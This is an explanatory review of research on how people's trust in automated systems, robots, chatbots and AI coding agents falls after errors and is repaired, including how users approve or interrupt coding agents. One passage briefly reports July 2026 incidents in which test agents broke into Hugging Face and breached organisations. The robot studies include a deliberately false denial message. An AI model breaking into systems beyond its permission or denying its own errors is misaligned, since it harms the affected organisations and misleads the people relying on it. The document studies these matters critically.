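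A driver who receives a takeover request has to act, whereas a forecaster who is allowed to adjust a number can leave it unchanged. Each request also reminds the driver that the car cannot always drive itself. The idea that people trust a system more when they can intervene may therefore not apply to drivers in the same way.

### Whether information beforehand reduces the drop

In the second study, the informed groups learned before driving that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors. They also received a detailed description of how the car would stop and experienced a malfunction during practice. The other groups heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

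Trust fell by 0.08 points after the malfunction among informed drivers and by 0.47 among uninformed ones. Kraus and colleagues concluded that information can prevent the loss of trust, but they tested each group separately. The temporary drop was significant in the uninformed group (p = .039) and not in the informed one (p = .199), and that difference in significance does not show that the groups differ.

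Their published figures allow a rough direct test. Measured against the average of the ratings just before and just after the malfunction, trust dipped by 0.45 points in the uninformed group and 0.12 in the informed one. The difference of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could be due to chance. Subtracting the dips in the corresponding groups without a malfunction raises the difference to 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.27, making it barely statistically significant. The evidence favours an effect of information, but it comes from groups of 11 to 13 people and depends partly on how trust happened to change in the groups without a malfunction.

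If the effect is real, the explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Drivers in the first study had also practised with a malfunction, but without an explanation, and their trust fell by 0.63 points when it happened again. A driver who knows that glare can confuse the sensors can treat the stop as a known weakness of the car, while one who has only seen the car stop once may conclude from a second stop that it is unreliable. This comparison between two studies is only suggestive, and a better test would give some drivers the explanation and others the practice.

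Telling drivers about malfunctions did not noticeably reduce their trust at the outset. Between the first questionnaire and the start of the main drive, average trust rose from 4.85 to 5.19 among informed participants and from 4.85 to 5.33 among the others. Unlike participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, who received a general warning, the informed drivers were told a cause and what would follow, so they knew what to look for. It is less clear whether this made their trust better calibrated, because steady trust is appropriate only if the car's failures are as rare and harmless as drivers believe.

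### Passengers who depend on a remote operator

A driverless taxi may have no steering wheel for the passenger to use. Some companies employ remote staff who can help a stuck vehicle, which provides third-party oversight. The passenger's confidence in her own driving then has no direct effect on what happens, because she cannot replace the car's decisions with her own. She can only decide whether to get in, and perhaps whether to ask the car to stop.

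Results from drivers therefore can't show how much the promise of a remote operator reassures passengers. The bank customers who followed a banker's advice are in some ways a closer comparison, because they too depended on a person whose work they couldn't see. But the banker reviewed the advice before customers received it, whereas a remote operator may join only after the car has failed. The operator could limit the loss of trust by ending the problem quickly, but could also draw attention to a failure that the passenger would otherwise have mistaken for ordinary traffic.

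### Separating control from error

To find out whether an override softens an error, researchers have to vary the two independently. Some people can take over and others cannot, and in each group some experience an error and others do not. The softening effect is then

(trust lost to the error without control) − (trust lost to the error with control)

Each loss is the difference in trust between people who experienced the error and people with the same degree of control who did not. Comparing only trust levels after the error would be misleading. Suppose trust falls from 6 to 5 among drivers who can take over, and from 5 to 4 among passengers who cannot. The drivers trust the car more after the error, but both groups have lost one point, so control has not reduced the loss.

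Neither the plant experiments nor the Ulm studies have this design, because all the operators could switch to manual control and all the drivers could take the wheel. Kraus and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how much control drivers feel they have. Comparing better and worse automation would not separate the effect of control from the effect of mistakes, because a more capable car usually makes fewer mistakes and also needs the driver less. For example, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied 20 people in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa, where one drive used a more capable system that handled most events by itself. Dietvorst and colleagues did vary control in the forecasting experiment that let people choose again after feedback, but every participant learned of errors.

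The closest evidence concerns people who use an override rather than merely have one. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants each completed 40 rounds of a memory task. In each round, they chose which of two pictures they thought they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid.

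With only two pictures, anyone who ended up right after a wrong recommendation must have overruled the aid. Wrong recommendations reduced trust less when the final answer was right, so people lost less trust when they had rejected the bad advice. We would expect this if overriding an error limits the loss of trust by preventing the error's consequences. There was also a weaker, only marginally significant tendency in the opposite direction. Wrong recommendations reduced trust more when the participant's own first answer had been right, perhaps because the aid then looked worse than the person it was supposed to help.

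However, participants chose whether to overrule the aid. Those who rejected a wrong recommendation may have remembered the picture clearly, or trusted the aid less to begin with and so had less trust to lose. Because everyone could reject every recommendation, the experiment cannot show what would have happened to people who had to accept the aid's answer.

An experiment that varied control and error separately would have to be much larger than those in Ulm, where an unexplained malfunction lowered trust by about half a point. If control halved this loss, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each of four groups, or 400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate assumes that ratings would vary as much as they did in the second study.

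They would also need a measure of reliance that works for everyone, because people without controls can't show distrust by taking over, as drivers can. Offering all participants the same choice afterwards, such as whether to ride in the car again or drive an ordinary one, would make their reliance comparable.

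## A robot's first, second and third error, and what apologies repair

Drivers in Ulm had regained most of their lost trust by the rating after a malfunction, although nobody had told them what went wrong. Researchers who study trust repair ask whether what a system says or does after an error can restore more trust, or restore it sooner. Much of their work uses robots that speak to the user.

### Three errors in ten boxes

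In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested four kinds of message: an apology, a denial, an explanation and a promise. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), a news item about the study, 240 people each worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with one kind of message.

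*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes a task set in a virtual warehouse. The robot picks up a box and shows it to the participant, who compares its serial number with one on a screen and then accepts or rejects it. The team gains a point for each correct box placed on the conveyor belt and loses one for each incorrect box. The robot errs by presenting the wrong box. Participants could therefore override the robot, and when they caught an error, they lost only time and a chance to score.

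Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, used the same kind of task in a smaller study. The robot showed the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns, and then gave one of these messages:

- **Apology:** "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- **Denial:** "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- **Explanation:** "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
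- **Promise:** "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

In *Three Strikes*, apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three errors. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well.

If the messages in *Three Strikes* were similar, this ranking makes sense. Participants could see the serial number, so they knew the denial was false, and the explanation told them nothing new. Promises did about as well as apologies, although repetition should have hurt promises most because the robot broke its promise twice. In research cited by *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), however, a broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler repairs did.

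### Whether the first error costs the most

*Three Strikes* can't show whether the first error damaged trust more than the second or third, because participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once. It also can't show that three errors are a limit, although Robert suggested this when he said the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". To find a limit, researchers would have to compare groups that saw one, two or three errors.

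To give an idea of what to expect, the table applies the Beta benchmark to two users who both expect the robot to be right 98% of the time. One bases this on evidence worth five past trials, the other on evidence worth 50. The robot makes errors at boxes 3, 6 and 9.

| Error | Expectation worth 5 trials | Expectation worth 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98.6% to 86.3% | 98.1% to 96.2% |
| Second | 89.0% to 80.9% | 96.4% to 94.6% |
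| Third | 83.8% to 77.9% | 94.8% to 93.2% |

The first error should lower trust about twice as much as the third (12 points against 6) for the user with little evidence. For the other user, all three errors should lower trust by nearly the same amount. Neither user's trust should return to 98% by the end, since the robot got three boxes in ten wrong. A message that fully restored their trust would have misled them, so it is partly good that all four strategies failed.

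The 2022 study measured trust around each error. According to Esterwood's summary, the messages significantly affected trust only after the second one. People may excuse a first error whatever the robot says, as Riley's results also suggested, and by the third they may have made up their minds. But the study had only 100 participants, about 20 to 25 for each version of the robot. Groups that small can reliably show only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed moderate effects after the first and third errors.

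How well a promise worked depended on how much the participant liked the idea of working with robots, but this attitude made no significant difference to how well the other messages worked.

### Comparing an apology with silence

Because trust often recovers without any repair, researchers who want to find out what an apology adds need a second group who see the same error and the same later performance but hear nothing:

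effect of the apology = trust with the apology − trust with silence

Suppose trust falls from 6 to 4 after an error, the robot apologises, and trust rises to 5.5 over the next five boxes. If trust rises to 5.3 over the same period when the robot says nothing, the apology accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.5 points regained.

The 2022 study had such a group, whose robot stayed silent throughout. Esterwood and Robert also reviewed earlier experiments with robots and found little agreement among them.

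| Message | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 studies | 3 studies | 1 study: lowered trust in the robot's performance |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 1: depended on the kind of trust |
| Explanation | 1 | 3 | 1: robot seemed less deceitful, but no more able or honest |
| Promise | 0 | 0 | 1: worked only together with an explanation; 1: robot seemed more benevolent, but no more able or honest |

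All three studies in which apologies failed compared them with saying nothing. A study that compares an apology only with a denial could show a clear advantage for the apology even if silence would have worked just as well.

The best evidence comes from a later meta-analysis, which the University of Michigan School of Information describes in another news item. It combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, to compare trust repair strategies with no repair. The strategies had a small effect overall. Apologies and explanations worked best, but had limited success.

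The average effect of an apology may not hold for every robot or every person. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) suggests that an apology may work better on people who think robots can feel emotion. Making the robot look human does not reliably help. In another experiment that Esterwood summarises, people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologised, denied fault or made promises.

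### An algorithm that visibly improves

A system can also repair trust by improving. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this with 452 online workers who forecast the number of calls to a call centre. Participants made eight practice forecasts, learning the true number after each, and then a ninth, the only one that affected their bonus. Some also saw an adviser's forecast in every practice round, while others first encountered the adviser in the ninth. The researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software, but the forecasts were the same.

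One version of the adviser missed by 5.5% on average and showed no trend. Another missed by 12.0% in the first round and improved every round, to 4.5% in the eighth. In the ninth round, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. The table shows the average percentage weight they gave the advice.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Software |
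|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight forecasts, no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight forecasts, steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the software err without improving gave its advice 35 points less weight than people who had never seen its forecasts. The weight given to the human expert's advice showed no such drop. People gave 24 points more weight to software that improved than to software that did not, even though the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was slightly larger (6.3% against 5.5%).

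This preference was sensible because participants had to judge the ninth forecast, not the average of the first eight. In a pretest, people working alone missed by about 5.5%. By the formula for combining two forecasts, an adviser with the same typical error should get a weight of 50%, and one that now misses by 4.5% should get about 60%. Participants gave nearly the right weight to the improving software, too little to the software that did not improve, and too much to the human who did not improve. These comparisons are rough, however. The 24-point gap between the human and the software that did not improve had a standard error of about 12 points and was only marginally significant.

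Berger and colleagues' design isolates the effect of visible improvement, because the comparison group also saw eight imperfect forecasts. The researchers recorded each participant's reliance only in the last round, so the study does not show whether any one person's reliance recovered. Reliance on the improving software ended 11 points below reliance on the software nobody had seen, and the researchers report no direct test of that gap.

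Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, ran experiments with 905 participants on work such as tattoo design, law and logistics. Participants' preference for humans over AI was smaller when both had improved over time. This supports the view of Reich and colleagues that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

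A chatbot can correct a false statement in the same conversation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then gave them a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. One group later read a correction on a web page, another heard it from Drew, and a third heard it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

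| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 2.79 points |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 3.00 points |
| Web page | 4.76 | 2.61 points |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount, but Drew seemed more trustworthy after correcting himself than after either of the other two corrections, and both differences were statistically significant.

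Sen and Lee conclude that Drew's credibility was undamaged only when he corrected himself. Their design can't establish this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group went without a correction. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less when Drew corrected himself.

Choosing the right comparison group is also harder here than with the robot. People who believed the claim about spinach learned of this first error only from the correction, so without it they would have had no reason to lose trust. Sen and Lee would need one group that never learned of the mistake, to measure trust without an error, and another that learned only that the claim was false, to measure how far trust falls without a repair.

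Self-correction also combines repair with evidence of competence, because Drew both admitted the mistake and gave an accurate, reasoned answer. In the other groups, that answer came from the web page or Dr. Kerry, so it was evidence of their competence instead. Participants who heard from Dr. Kerry, the expert chatbot, rated its trustworthiness at 5.29, above Drew's 4.79.

### When a human takes over after an error

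Sen and Lee's experiment is only indirect evidence of what happens when a human steps in, because neither Dr. Kerry nor the web page was a person. It suggests that a human could give the user the right answer as effectively as the AI could, but that the AI would look worse than if it had corrected itself. That judgment may be fair, since a system that catches its own mistakes needs less checking than one that depends on somebody else to find them.

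*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recommends that robots ask for human confirmation after repeated errors, because after as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot another task. The study tested expressions and apologies but did not test asking for confirmation. People regained much of their trust in how the robot communicated, but only part of their trust in its competence.

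If a human support agent takes over after a chatbot's mistake and stays until the end of the conversation, the customer can't see whether the chatbot has recovered, just as an operator who has switched to manual control can't see whether the automatic system has. She may leave happy with the company and still distrust the chatbot. Experimenters would therefore have to measure trust in the AI separately from trust in the whole service. They would also need at least three groups who see the same error: one in which the AI corrects it, one in which a human does, and one in which a human corrects it and then returns the task to the AI, so that customers can see how it performs.

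### Whether the system has earned the trust back

Trust repair can do harm if it works on people whose distrust is justified. In Esterwood's theory, apologies encourage people to forgive, promises encourage them to forget the past, explanations inform them, and denials misinform them. On this account, only explanations work by telling people something that could help them predict the next error.

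A repair can make people think a robot has learned from an error when it has not. One of Sen and Lee's participants said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the false statement and its correction. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants in which people used an algorithm more if it carried a "learning" label. A company could put such a label on a system that had stopped improving.

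Some philosophers would object to chatbot apologies even if the apologies had no effect on trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compares different kinds of apology from chatbots, discusses the argument that a chatbot cannot apologise because it has no beliefs or intentions. One reply is that users knowingly play along, as they would with a character in a story. This may answer the worry about sincerity, but a user who plays along can still misjudge how often the chatbot is wrong.

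The best defence of trust repair is that accurately telling users a fault has been fixed makes their trust better calibrated. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, the robot blames a wrong delivery on a smudged camera and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again."

Suppose the warehouse robot makes three errors in ten boxes, then says that a smudge on its lens caused them and that the lens is now clean. A user who initially expected 98% accuracy, and gave that expectation the weight of five trials, should expect about 79% (11.9/15) after the errors. If the robot's explanation is true, she can disregard the errors, and her expectation rises to 99% (11.9/12). But if it is false and the robot still gets three boxes in ten wrong, she will be 29 points too optimistic if she believes it.

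She can find out which is true by continuing to check the boxes. A robot that is right only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting the next five boxes right and a 3% chance of getting the next ten right. Someone who asks a chatbot about nutrition has no serial number to check the answer against, so they may believe a false promise of improvement for much longer.

Berger and colleagues recommend that companies show users how a system's current advice compares with its earlier advice and publish regular reports on its performance. For the robot, that could mean telling users its error rate before and after the staff cleaned the lens.

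## Users who approve and interrupt AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing the result. If a programmer tells it to fix a bug, it may search the code, change three files and run the tests before reporting back. The programmer can check each step, as the warehouse robot's partners checked each box, or let the agent work and watch for trouble.

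Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action. Users can also turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Permission requests and interruptions both let users override the agent. A permission request lets the user stop a bad command before it runs, provided that they read the request. An interruption may come too late, because a user who has turned on automatic approval may have only seconds to notice that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder.

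### Approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. It measured experience by the number of sessions a person had completed, and included everyone who had signed up after 19 September 2025. It counted interruptions per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

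| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic attributes both increases to the same change in strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Because automatic approval becomes more common gradually, the researchers think it reflects "a steady accumulation of trust".

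Users who interrupt a coding agent more often are not necessarily supervising it more carefully or catching more mistakes, because they also interrupt for other reasons. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

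### Whether individual users changed

If Anthropic's explanation is right, people should interrupt more often when automatic approval is on. A rough calculation gives the size of the difference needed to explain the whole increase. Let m be the share of turns that users interrupt when they approve each action, and a the share they interrupt under automatic approval. If both rates stay the same as people gain experience, and only the mix of sessions changes, then

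0.8 × m + 0.2 × a = 5%

0.6 × m + 0.4 × a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%, assuming that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A 21-fold difference seems too large, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Comparing interruption rates with and without automatic approval would show how much of the increase comes from the change of strategy.

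Automatic approval could also become more common without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 80 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, the share who use it rises from 20% to 40%. Some of the others may have left because the agent made a serious mistake. Users would then seem to have grown more trusting because the least trusting had left.

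Selection on this scale is plausible because very few people could have reached 750 sessions. Anthropic published its findings 152 days after 19 September, so even the earliest users in the sample had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent this much may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

The interruptions are harder to explain by users leaving after bad experiences. People whose agent keeps going wrong probably interrupt it more than others do, so the interruption rate should fall when they leave. But heavy users may include more professional programmers, who spot trouble sooner. If so, selection could raise both the approval and interruption rates.

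The agent also improved during the study, so experienced users may have let it do more because it had become better. Beginners' sessions came from the whole period, but users who reached 750 sessions had needed time to get there and were using a later version. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The figures for users in general don't include a measure of success, so they can't show whether people relied on the agent more because it succeeded more often.

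Researchers could rule out selection by following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th, but the logs would still record reliance rather than trust. Claude Code asked for permission by default during the study, which Anthropic acknowledges pushed new users towards approving each action. Someone who turns on automatic approval after 50 sessions may trust the agent more, or may have just discovered the setting or grown tired of clicking.

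### Approval by habit

Anthropic has since stopped asking most subscribers to approve each action unless they choose manual review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. It also says that auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without stopping, did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tested.

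The 97% approval rate does not prove that people had stopped checking, because that share of the proposed actions may have been fine. The same caution applies to the Catalan prison officials who almost always agreed with their risk assessment system. A better test would be to insert harmless but clearly wrong commands among the requests and count how many of them users reject.

The new default will also make later logs harder to compare with earlier ones. Automatic approval is now on unless users turn it off, so its use could rise sharply even if their trust hasn't changed.

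Watching an agent works best when users can undo its actions. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Interrupting the agent after one of these actions is useless. People also seemed less involved in complex work, with some human involvement visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so both percentages are probably too high.

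On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses may prevent errors that a user would miss, but only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish that they do. In the Ulm simulator, takeover requests slightly lowered drivers' trust, and an agent's questions could do the same by reminding users of its limits.

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable if most approvals are automatic anyway. The case for having people watch the agent instead is weaker, because the logs record how often people stepped in but not how many serious errors the agent made or how many of those errors people stopped in time.

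### What developers say about their trust

In its yearly surveys for 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. In the *2024 Developer Survey* (Stack Overflow, 2024), 43% of respondents trusted the output and 31% were sceptical. A year later, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it (Stack Overflow, 2025).

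Over the same year, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stated trust fell while use grew. Some developers may use tools they distrust because their employers expect it, or because they can test code before relying on it.

People who used AI more also trusted it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. As with Claude Code, experience may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less.

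In its survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked instead about trust in "the output from AI tools or AI agents", without mentioning accuracy. It also replaced the scale from trust to distrust with six statements, and 14,304 people each chose one.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
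| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" to get 87%, and calls this "a huge increase from 31% last year". Its own 2025 results give 33%, but with either figure, the two surveys can't show whether trust rose or fell. A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily choose the most popular answer in 2026, which was to trust only what they can verify. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23% for 2026, which would be a fall.

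A question about attitudes changed less. The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools was 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The share with a very favourable view rose from 23% to 32%, but some of that rise may have come from Stack Overflow renaming the next option from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which could have led more people to choose "very favorable".

The respondents are also not a random sample. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, they choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow changed its question about using AI in 2026, so the figures for use, like those for trust, are not directly comparable with earlier years.

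Developers' reported use of AI fits the idea that their trust depends on being able to check its work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

*AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology publication @IT, describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project). Skipping the check may be sensible for a throwaway prototype, but the gap suggests that stated distrust is a poor guide to how carefully people supervise an agent.

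### Surveys before and during the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. To learn whether such news affects trust in coding agents, researchers need to compare answers to the same questions from before and after it.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals on their use of agents. Use at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the 2025 survey, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about security had fallen from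 56% to 44%. Repeating these questions would show whether concern about security has risen again since July.

The 2026 annual survey cannot serve as the later measurement. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, people answered it between 23 June and 5 August, so its totals mix answers from before and after the incidents. If the individual answers are dated, researchers could compare people who responded before the news with those who responded after it. They would have to allow for differences between the two groups, since the keenest Stack Overflow readers probably answer first.

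A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has the same problem, but JetBrains did repeat its questions. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* reports the share of developers willing to leave various tasks to AI.

| Task | April–June 2025 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the main code of an application | 18% | 50% |
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
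| Reviewing code, with no human | 33% | 43% |

Developers' willingness to let AI write code rose by 32 points, but their willingness to let it review code rose by only 10. Most still wanted a human to check the code, even as they let AI write more of it. Any effect of the incidents on these answers was too small or came too late to reverse the rise.

### An agent's first serious mistake

Hearing about other people's agents making mistakes is different from losing your own files. Neither Anthropic's study nor these surveys track individual users before and after an agent's first serious mistake. Such mistakes could still have a large effect on individual users even though automatic approval rises smoothly on average, because they happen at different times. If one user turns automatic approval off after a serious mistake in her 30th session and another does so in his 300th, the average hardly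 changes at either point.

A company with session logs could measure the effect by comparing users who experience a serious mistake with similar users who have not:

effect of the mistake = change among affected users − change among similar users

If automatic approval fell from 40% of sessions to 25% among users affected by a serious mistake, but rose from 40% to 42% among other users, the mistake would have reduced reliance by 17 percentage points. The comparison would need to match users on the difficulty of their work and how they supervised the agent before the mistake, because ambitious tasks and automatic approval both make serious mistakes more likely. It would also need to include people who stopped using the agent, since leaving them out would hide the strongest reactions.

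Researchers could use the same logs to test whether users lose less trust after an error when they have more control over the agent. Someone who approved the command that deleted her files shares the blame, so she may lose less trust in the agent than someone who let it run without approval. She may also lose more, because she has learned that her own checking does not protect her. The logs alone would not show whether she trusts the agent less or has less confidence in her own supervision, so researchers would have to ask her about both.
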